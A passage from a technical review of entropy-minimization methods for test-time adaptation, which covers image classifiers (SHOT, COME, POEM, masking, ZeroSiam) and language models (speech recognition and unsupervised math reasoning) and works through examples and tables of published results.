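The entropy rule did not help EATA, although resetting after every batch raised its accuracy by 51 points. AETTA detected that failure, which is strong evidence that it provides information entropy alone does not. But it also triggered unnecessary resets, which lowered the accuracy of three of the stable methods by five to six points each. A user who doesn't know whether a method will fail has to weigh a large possible gain against this smaller loss.

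### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Kim and colleagues take a different approach that requires a collection of models and some labeled source data. Earlier researchers had found that, on many datasets, the source and target accuracies of different models lie close to a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{target}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{source}}) + b$$

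Here $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same line, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can find $a$ and $b$ from agreement and then convert each model's source accuracy into an estimate for the target. For example, if $a$ is 0.75 and $b$ is 0, a source accuracy of 95% gives an estimated target accuracy of 89%.

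On some shifts, unadapted models do not follow a line. Under severe Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, a linear fit explained at most 39% of the variation in either accuracy or agreement, but after Tent it explained nearly all of it. The next table shows how far three kinds of estimate were from the true accuracy, in points, before and after Tent. The entropy-threshold method treats a target prediction as correct if its entropy is below a threshold chosen on labeled source data, so it relies on the relation between entropy and correctness across images. iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in new locations.

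| Target data | Average confidence | Entropy threshold | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 17.4 → 7.7 | 8.3 → 4.3 | 5.9 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 18.3 → 14.9 | 5.1 → 6.6 | 7.2 → 0.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 17.3 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 6.0 → 4.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 21.7 → 6.9 | 14.9 → 3.0 | 13.5 → 2.3 |
| iWildCam | 23.9 → 28.0 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 2.8 → 3.0 |

After adaptation, the agreement line gave the best estimates on all five datasets. The improvement was large on three, small on ImageNet-C and absent on iWildCam.

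Kim and colleagues explain the better fit with a theorem about linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes. If a shift multiplies the class means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviations by $\gamma$ without changing any directions, the accuracies lie exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. In real networks under Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the source and target class means was 0.69 before adaptation. Updating the batch normalization statistics alone raised it to 0.988, and Tent raised it to 0.990. The entropy step therefore added almost nothing to this alignment, and the method may depend more on batch normalization than on entropy minimization.

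The linear fits relating results on source data to results on shifted data were less reliable for networks without batch normalization. For a method that adapts only the final classifier, the fit explained 80% of the variation in accuracy but only 46% of the variation in agreement. Models adapted with very small learning rates also deviated from the line. When Kim and colleagues used source accuracy to choose a learning rate for ImageNet-C, the result was 9.7 points below the best available.

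The amount of source data needed is a smaller obstacle, since 5% was enough on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1% on the others. More seriously, the tests mostly left out the networks in which entropy minimization is most likely to collapse. For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues used only SAR, because the other methods collapsed. Two collapsed models that predict the same class for every image always agree, so their agreement rate would suggest perfect accuracy.

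## Can the loss be changed so that it does not reward confident mistakes?

A different loss can penalize collapse more heavily or limit how confident a model becomes. But it still has to work without labels, so each alternative replaces them with an assumption about the target data. The six points that shifted by 1.6 are a useful test case because minimizing entropy moved their boundary in the wrong direction.

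### Spreading predictions over the classes

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced SHOT, which adapts a trained model without its source data. SHOT keeps the final classifier fixed and trains the layers that compute the embeddings. It combines pseudo-labels with a loss called information maximization:

$$L_{\text{IM}} = \frac1n\sum_i H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction over $n$ inputs. The first term is ordinary prediction entropy, and the second rewards an average prediction that is spread over the classes. An extended version of the paper, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), describes the goal as outputs that are "individually certain and globally diverse".

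Suppose a model classifies ten photographs as cats or dogs with full confidence. The table shows the loss and the highest possible accuracy for each set of answers.

| Answers | Loss | Best accuracy, 5 cats and 5 dogs | Best accuracy, 9 cats and 1 dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "cat" | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 9 "cat", 1 "dog" | −0.33 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 "cat", 5 "dog" | −0.69 | 100% | 60% |

A constant answer always has a loss of zero, whatever its confidence, because the two terms cancel. Information maximization therefore removes the reward for collapse. But the loss is always lowest for an even split, so if nine of the photographs show cats, the model can lower it by labeling four of them as dogs.

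The gradient shows how this happens. With two classes, a descent step changes each logit in proportion to

$$p_i(1-p_i)\left(z_i - \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

Information maximization pushes each logit away from the logit of the average prediction instead of away from zero. For the six moved points, the average probability of the positive class is 0.94, a logit of 2.75. The points at 0.6 and 1.1 have logits of 1.2 and 2.2, both below 2.75, so their predictions move toward the negative class. With the loss summed over the points and a step size of 1, the boundary goes from 0 to 0.60, 1.68 and 2.77, then settles at about 2.63, inside the correct gap, which corrects all three mistakes.

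This worked because each class has three points. If nine of ten photographs show cats and the average probability of "cat" is 0.85, a cat photograph with a "cat" probability of 0.80 moves toward "dog". The problem is worse when images arrive in class order, since a whole batch may belong to one class. One could replace the even split with the true class proportions, but only if they are known.

### Limiting confidence with a Dirichlet distribution

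Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, give the model a way to express that it does not know the class. They treat the exponentials of the $K$ logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. If $S=\sum_j e^{z_j}$, each class receives a belief $m_k$, and the rest is uncertainty $u$:

$$m_k = \frac{e^{z_k}-1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

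The class beliefs and the uncertainty $u$ add up to 1. For example, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give beliefs of 0.60, 0.10 and 0, and an uncertainty of 0.30. COME minimizes the entropy of all four numbers, so a model can also lower the loss by moving all the belief into $u$.

One weakness is that $u$ depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers $u$ from 0.30 to 0.11. Cross-entropy training depends only on the probabilities, so a given value of $u$ has no fixed meaning. A negative logit also gives a negative belief, whose entropy is undefined.

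COME therefore also tries to keep $u$ within $\delta$ of its value before adaptation, $u_0$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the top probability would then satisfy

$$p_{\text{top}} \le \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-K/(u_0-\delta)}}$$

With 1,000 classes and $u=K/S$, this limit is indistinguishable from 1 for every input. The proof, however, uses a different definition, $u=K/\log S$. With that definition and $\delta=0$, the limit is 0.75 if $\log S$ starts at 8 and 0.96 if it starts at 10, so inputs with less initial evidence do get a lower limit. (For the original definition, a simpler argument gives a useful limit of $1-(K-1)(u_0-\delta)/K$ when no logit is negative. In the three-class example it is 0.80.)

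The method treats the length of each logit vector as a constant when computing the gradient, rather than enforcing the constraint directly. This removes the incentive to lower entropy by scaling up the logits. If updates to the shared weights change the length anyway, the method does not restore it.

Fixing the length produces most of the improvement in average accuracy. On severe ImageNet-C corruptions with a vision transformer, Tent's average accuracy was 52.8%. Replacing softmax entropy with the entropy of the Dirichlet opinion gave 52.7%, fixing the length alone gave 60.9%, and doing both gave 61.2%. The Dirichlet entropy mattered more in the worst case, where adding it to the fixed length raised accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7%.

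Nearly two thirds of the average gain of 8.4 points comes from snow and frost, where Tent had fallen below the unadapted model. On snow, COME raised Tent's accuracy from 10.5% to 58.7%. It also raised the accuracy of stronger methods, EATA from 62.1% to 64.5% and SAR from 54.2% to 64.2%. When half of the inputs came from classes the model had never seen, COME raised Tent's accuracy on the known classes from 68.6% to 71.0%.

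These results are good evidence that COME prevents some collapses. But COME assumes that the model's initial uncertainty is informative under the shift. A confident mistake starts with little uncertainty, so COME sets a high limit on its confidence and hardly restrains it.

### Betting on a change in entropy

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) try to make entropies on target data resemble those of the original model on source data, without assuming that lower entropy is always better. They call their method POEM.

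POEM first records the distribution of entropies on unlabeled source images that were not used for training. For each target image, it computes the rank $r$, the fraction of source entropies that are lower. Without a shift, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. POEM tests this by betting play money. It starts with 1 unit and multiplies its wealth after each image by

$$1+\varepsilon(r-0.5)$$

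POEM must choose $\varepsilon$, which lies between −2 and 2, before processing the image. With $\varepsilon=1$, ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 raise the wealth to $1.4\times1.3\times1.2=2.18$. If there is no shift, the expected factor is 1 for any $\varepsilon$, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, so large wealth is evidence of a shift. An online learning algorithm adjusts $\varepsilon$ to make the bets as profitable as possible.

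The same bet determines the update. POEM replaces the rank $r$ with

$$Q(r)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}r^2+\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)r$$

and looks up the source entropy at that rank, $\tilde H$. A gradient step then reduces $\tfrac12(H-\tilde H)^2$, with $\tilde H$ held fixed. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, an image at rank 0.8 gets a target rank of 0.72, so its entropy should fall. If entropies have been too low and $\varepsilon$ is −1, an image at rank 0.2 gets a target of 0.28, so its entropy should rise. In the experiments, POEM also skips very uncertain images and gives more weight to confident ones.

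When there is no shift, $\varepsilon$ stays near zero, $Q(r)$ is almost equal to $r$, and the weights hardly change. Bar and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping Gaussian classes and a classifier whose boundary is already optimal. Minimizing entropy moved the boundary until the classifier gave every input the same class, while POEM left it almost where it was. On ordinary ImageNet images, all the methods they tested kept roughly their original accuracy, but the entropy-minimizing ones tended to become less calibrated, so POEM's practical benefit there was better calibration.

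On severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with one image per update, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 62.2% for Tent. With a ResNet-50 that uses group normalization, POEM reached 38.9%, only 0.3 points above EATA.

Matching the source's average entropy can still leave half the predictions wrong. Suppose the source looked like the six points with the boundary in its best position, where their total entropy is 1.38 nats. After the move of 1.6, the total is only 1.00, so matching would raise it and push the boundary to the right. This is the correct direction, but the total reaches 1.38 when the boundary is at 0.37, which is still to the left of every point, so half the predictions are wrong. Comparing whole distributions of entropy could reveal the mismatch, but POEM's bet only tests whether the average rank is 0.5.

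POEM also assumes that the target data should be as easy to classify as the source data. If noise has destroyed the details that distinguish two breeds of dog, the model should be less certain, and matching the source's entropy distribution would make it overconfident. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class proportions can also trigger needless updates.

### Comparing masked views

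Another group of methods hides parts of an image and compares the resulting predictions. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, use a vision transformer's own attention to find the patches most likely to contain the object. They make copies of the image with increasing shares of these patches hidden, for example 0%, 10% and 20%. Both error and entropy rise as more of the object is hidden.

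Their loss has two parts. A consistency term trains each prediction to match those for less heavily masked copies, which it holds fixed. A ranking term compares a less masked copy $x_i$ with a more masked copy $x_j$:

$$\max\big(0,\;H(x_i)-H(x_j)+m\big)$$

This term lowers the entropy of the clearer copy unless it is already at least the margin $m$ below the other copy's entropy. With a margin of 0.05, entropies of 0.80 for the clearer copy and 0.90 for the other produce no update from this term, but 0.80 and 0.82 do. The term therefore does not constantly push entropy toward zero.

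The main experiments tested a vision transformer on 15 severe corruptions, one after another, without resetting the model. The table gives error rates in percent. Continual-MAE is an earlier method that also uses masking. The last column shows the results of updating with the true labels.

| Data | Unadapted | Tent | Continual-MAE | Ranked entropy | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 55.8 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 35.7 |
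| CIFAR-10-C | 28.2 | 23.5 | 12.6 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 23.4 | 16.1 |

On ImageNet-C, ranked entropy minimization came within 3.5 points of training with labels. More than half of its lead over Continual-MAE comes from fog, where its error was 35.4%, compared with 64.3% for Continual-MAE. Ranked entropy minimization took about twice as long as Tent but less than a third as long as Continual-MAE.

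The loss still allows collapse. A constant, fully confident answer has zero consistency loss, and its ranking loss is only the margin. *Family Matters* (2025), which compares ways of masking, combines consistency with ordinary entropy averaged over the views, and the same answer makes both terms zero. Even so, masking the object prevented collapse on all three datasets in *Ranked Entropy Minimization*, so the gradual updates evidently help in practice.

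The ranking term could also strengthen a mistake based on the background. If a model calls a landbird a waterbird because of the lake behind it, hiding the bird may barely change the entropy. The two entropies then differ by less than the required margin, and the update makes the wrong prediction more confident. DeYO would skip such an image. Han and colleagues note that their method relies on masking to reduce accuracy and raise entropy, that this does not hold for some images, and that they have no rigorous proof.

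Masking can also work on 3D point clouds. *MAMVI* (2026) hides parts of them and finds that entropy minimization and agreement between views complement each other. Two masked views raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 69.7%, but accuracy kept rising with more views, and the method uses 12 by default.

### Two outputs from one embedding

*ZeroSiam* needs neither masks nor source data. It inserts a small linear layer, the predictor, between the embedding and the classifier. The network then has two outputs for each image: the original prediction $p^r$, and a prediction $p^o$ that passes through the extra layer. The loss is

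$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ is a symmetric measure of how much the two predictions differ, and the gradient treats $p^r$ as fixed. The final answers come from $p^r$.

The predictor starts as an identity map, so $p^o$ and $p^r$ are equal at first and the first step is ordinary entropy minimization. After that, the predictor changes quickly. A single linear layer can learn to lower entropy by scaling up all the logits or favoring one class, which makes $p^o$ differ from $p^r$. The second term then penalizes the difference. In the experiments, the predictor changed more when the class mix was more uneven, which fits the idea that it absorbs these shortcuts.

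The formula alone does not rule out collapsed solutions as minima, although the paper claims that this design does. Both terms are zero if both outputs assign every image to the same class with probability 1. If the method avoids collapse, the reason must be the path that the updates take. The ablations suggest that much of the gain over Tent comes from having two different outputs. In one test with a vision transformer, Tent was 47.3% accurate, a fixed predictor with random deviations from the identity reached 60.7%, and a learned predictor reached 64.1%.

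The new losses are hard to compare across papers because the papers report different baselines. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5, accuracy without adaptation is 39.8% in *COME*, 51.7% in the POEM experiments, 44.2% in the ranked entropy experiments and 29.9% in *ZeroSiam*. *ZeroSiam* does, however, compare several methods on the same five networks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with COME built on DeYO.

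| Test stream | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | DeYO | COME | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled images | 29.0 | 33.5 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 50.1 |
| Images in class order | 29.0 | 30.9 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 52.9 |
| All corruptions mixed | 29.9 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 34.4 | 44.2 |
| One image per update | 29.0 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 52.5 |
| One per update, only initial mistakes | 29.0 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 52.0 |

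ZeroSiam had the highest average accuracy in every test, although EATA was close when the corruptions were mixed. COME hardly changed the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with group normalization. On mixed corruptions, the network was 30.0% accurate with COME and 30.6% accurate without adaptation, so COME's success with vision transformers does not carry over to every network.

The last row is the most relevant to confident mistakes. The models adapted only on images they had initially misclassified, then classified the full set. ZeroSiam lost half a point compared with adapting on all images. One small vision transformer went from 1.8% to 26.1% accuracy on noisy images after adapting on its mistakes. This is strong evidence that a model can improve even when it is wrong about nearly every target image, but it does not show that those mistakes were confident or that they formed clusters under the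 wrong class.

### When a whole cluster has the wrong class

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a model confidently labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". Information maximization gives this model the same loss as a correct one. COME measures little uncertainty in its predictions, and POEM detects no shift because their entropies resemble those on the source data. The masking losses and ZeroSiam do not penalize the error either, because they depend on how predictions relate to one another, and swapping two class names throughout leaves those relations unchanged. None of these losses contains the information needed to undo the swap.

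A missing class is easier to correct. In an invented batch with equal numbers of cats, dogs and foxes, the model gives these probabilities:

| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Fox | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The model classifies every fox as a dog. If the logits could move freely, an entropy step of size 1 would increase the lead of "dog" over "fox" by 0.43 for each fox. Information maximization, again summed over the images, would reduce this lead by 0.07 for each fox and increase it by 0.07 for each dog. It can start to separate the two groups correctly because it favors a mix of "fox" and "dog" predictions across the batch, and the model still gives the foxes a slightly higher "fox" probability than the dogs. If the dogs had the higher "fox" probability instead, the same loss would start to move their predictions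 toward "fox".

When the model retains no such hint, the correction needs information from outside its target predictions. Labeled source images can provide it, as in the label-propagation theorem, and so can knowledge of which features to trust. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* distinguishes feedback from tools, environments and users from signals such as entropy and confidence. Even a few labels could be effective. In the fox example, a cross-entropy step on one labeled fox reduces the lead of "dog" by 1.79, about four times the increase from an entropy step on one unlabeled fox.

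## Does the explanation hold for language models?

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens: short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It therefore has two kinds of prediction entropy. Token entropy measures its uncertainty about the next token, given the text so far. Sequence entropy measures its uncertainty about the whole answer, so it is closer to an image classifier's uncertainty about the class.

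### From tokens to answers

The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which leads to the chain rule for entropy:

$$H(Y\mid q) = \mathbb E_{y}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})$ is the distribution over the next token after the model has written $y_{<t}$, and the expectation is over answers sampled from the model.

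In an invented example, a model names a city. Its first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Paris" with probability 0.4. After "New", it writes "York" or "Delhi" with equal probability. The complete answers "New York", "New Delhi" and "Paris" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so their entropy is 1.09 nats. The chain rule gives the same total by adding the first token's entropy, 0.67 nats, to 0.6 × 0.69 nats for the second token, which the model writes only after "New".

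*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the sum of the token entropies along a randomly sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of the sequence entropy. In the example, the sum is 1.37 for either "New" answer and 0.67 for "Paris", and the average weighted by each answer's probability is 1.09, which equals the sequence entropy.

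### Why sharpening one transcript is different

A common shortcut is to generate one answer, hold it fixed, and minimize the token entropy along it. But changing the weights also changes which answers the model tends to write. If $\hat H(y)$ is the summed token entropy of answer $y$, the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla H = \mathbb E_y\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] + \mathbb E_y\big[\nabla\hat H(y)\big]$$

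In gradient descent, the path term on the left makes answers with high total entropy less probable, and the token term on the right sharpens each prediction along the sampled answers. The shortcut uses only the token term.

The two terms can have opposite signs. For the logit of "New", the token term is −0.10, so the shortcut makes "New" more probable. The path term is +0.17 because "New" leads to another uncertain choice. The full gradient is therefore +0.07, and descending it makes "Paris" more probable. "New" is the most probable first token, but "Paris" is the most probable complete answer, though it may still be the wrong city.

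Another estimate of sequence entropy is $-\log\pi(y)$ for a sampled answer $y$. If the sampled answers are held fixed, the gradient of this estimate is zero on average, so the path term alone gives the full gradient of the entropy.

### Speech with noise and accents

Huang and colleagues tested these objectives on Whisper, a speech recognition model that writes transcripts token by token. The recordings had added noise, non-native accents or languages other than English, so the experiments involve distribution shift. For each recording, they sampled 16 transcripts, updated the normalization parameters, and repeated this ten times. They restored the original weights before the next recording. The table gives the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, as a percentage.

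| Data | Unadapted | Fixed transcript | Sequence estimate | Both token-level terms | Both terms, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types of noise | 22.5 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Six accents | 19.4 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Seven languages | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

On noisy and accented speech, using both terms reduced errors about three to four times as much as the shortcut did. On Spanish-accented English, the shortcut raised the error from 18.3% to 19.5%, while both terms together lowered it to 17.6%. The advantage depends on having several samples, because with only one, the path term was so noisy that the shortcut did better.

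The last column uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial transcripts instead of committing to one token at a time. This can help even without adaptation. Huang and colleagues tested beam search alone in six conditions, and it had a lower error than adaptation with random samples in four of them. Adaptation on beam search transcripts had a lower error than beam search alone in five of the six. Part of the benefit of entropy minimization may therefore come from making the model's most probable complete transcript easier to find, as with "Paris" in the example.

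The rest of the explanation doesn't require different recordings to form clusters, because the model adapts to each recording separately. But one recording still provides many token predictions that share the same weights, much as one street scene provides many pixels.

### Mathematics without answers

Most of the language-model experiments test whether a model can make better use of abilities it already has on familiar tasks, rather than whether it can handle distribution shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* similarly distinguishes test-time adaptation, which mainly concerns robustness to distribution shift, from the broader category of test-time learning, which can also improve a model's ability at a task.

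In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, without using the answers. One method minimized token entropy directly. Two others used reinforcement learning, which gives each sampled answer a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The table compares these three methods with methods that used correct answers or tests of the output. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The figures are average scores in percent on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

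| Training | Uses labels | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Minimizing token entropy directly | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reward for low token entropy | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reward for high answer probability | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |

The reward for low token entropy came within a point of RLOO on both tasks. It uses only the path term, yet it did slightly better than the reward for high answer probability, which follows the full gradient.

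Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop reinforcement learning, so the comparison is not entirely free of labels. The gains also depend heavily on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three entropy methods raised the average mathematics score by less than one point, while RLOO raised it by about six. On a task that requires predicting an individual's values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% afterwards.

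### One prompt and ten steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, minimized token entropy on a single prompt, a problem about wind pressure on a sail. After ten steps, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. This equaled the best of the label-based models they compared, which had used 129,000 examples. (The paper prints a gain of 24.9 points, but its own averages differ by 21.9.)

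One problem about sails can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training must have changed how the model uses what it already knows. Some of that change may be fairly superficial. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from entropy minimization across several model families, but notes that Qwen2.5-Math models often score near zero before training because they struggle to follow instructions. Such a model can gain many points by presenting its answers properly. Gao and colleagues also found that their adapted model did best when it chose tokens with little randomness, so less erratic sampling may explain part of the improvement.

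The result also depends on choices that would be hard to make without labels. Gao and colleagues selected the prompt by sampling several answers and measuring how much their correctness varied, which requires knowing the correct answer. Average scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. The team preferred a training temperature whose results varied more, because it gave a better chance of a high peak, so a typical run would not reach 51.1%.

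Other models gained much less, and some got worse:

| Starting model | Before | After training on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 44.5 |

### When the leading answer is right

For an image classifier, most of a cluster must start on the correct side of the boundary. Similarly, a language model must start by giving the correct answer to a question more probability than any competing answer, though not necessarily more than half.

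He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze a closely related method that rewards the most common answer among several samples. If that answer has probability $p$, the best update under their objective raises it to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. The following invented example applies this update three times with $\beta=1$ to two questions.

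| Question | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A, after | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| B, before | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B, after | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Sharpening raises accuracy on question A and lowers it on question B. Average accuracy for a single sampled answer rises from 37.5% to about 49%, although the leading answer to each question stays the same. Accuracy on sampled answers can therefore rise because the model answers more consistently, even when no leading answer is corrected.

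He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 1, assuming that the same answer stays in the lead. The theorem therefore can't show whether training on other questions might change which answer leads.

Their experiments suggest that such changes are uncommon when a model trains on one problem at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding answers to which the model gave high probability. After training, the answer formed from the most probable tokens went from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one. Its correctness did not change on the other 22.

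Training on one problem can still correct another, because the problems share the model's weights. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two problems outside the training set. This resembles the image experiments in which adapting only on mistakes improved held-out accuracy. However, these were the same two problems that the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

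The most probable answer also depends on which outputs count as the same answer. Suppose a model can write the correct answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.4. Minimizing the entropy of the exact text favors the wrong answer. If the three versions count as one answer, the correct answer has probability 0.6 and is the more probable one. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers this way, minimizing entropy over their meanings.

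These results support the part of the cluster explanation about the starting point, since sharpening strengthens whichever answer is already most probable. They provide little evidence about whether similar prompts form clusters inside the network, because the theorem and the single-problem experiments concern competing answers to one question.

### Collapse in longer training

In the one-prompt experiment, mathematics scores peaked around step 10, then fell as entropy kept falling. He et al. found a similar pattern when training on about 17,000 problems. Rewarding the most common answer initially worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but accuracy later declined while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but training collapsed even with the most stable combination after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

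A language model can also lower entropy by changing the length of its answers. If a ten-token answer has a total entropy of 4 nats, the average is 0.4 nats per token. Adding 30 completely predictable tokens leaves the total at 4 but lowers the average to 0.1. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text, while a reward based on the product of token probabilities led to very short answers. Agarwal and colleagues defined their rewards as sums over tokens, whereas *No Free Lunch* (2025) divides by length, so results reported under the same name may come from different objectives.

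Another reward, self-certainty, measures how far each token distribution is from uniform:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $n$ is the length of the answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that self-certainty caused less severe degeneration than entropy in longer runs. He et al. also saw it decline more slowly. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that self-certainty can also make entropy collapse, and proposes comparing certainty across several answers instead of maximizing the average.

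He et al. report that training on small, specialized datasets can avoid collapse even when all the initial leading answers are wrong. The decline after ten steps on a single prompt shows that a small dataset doesn't always prevent it. They also find that when a model collapses depends more on the initial model than on the training settings. They use the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.
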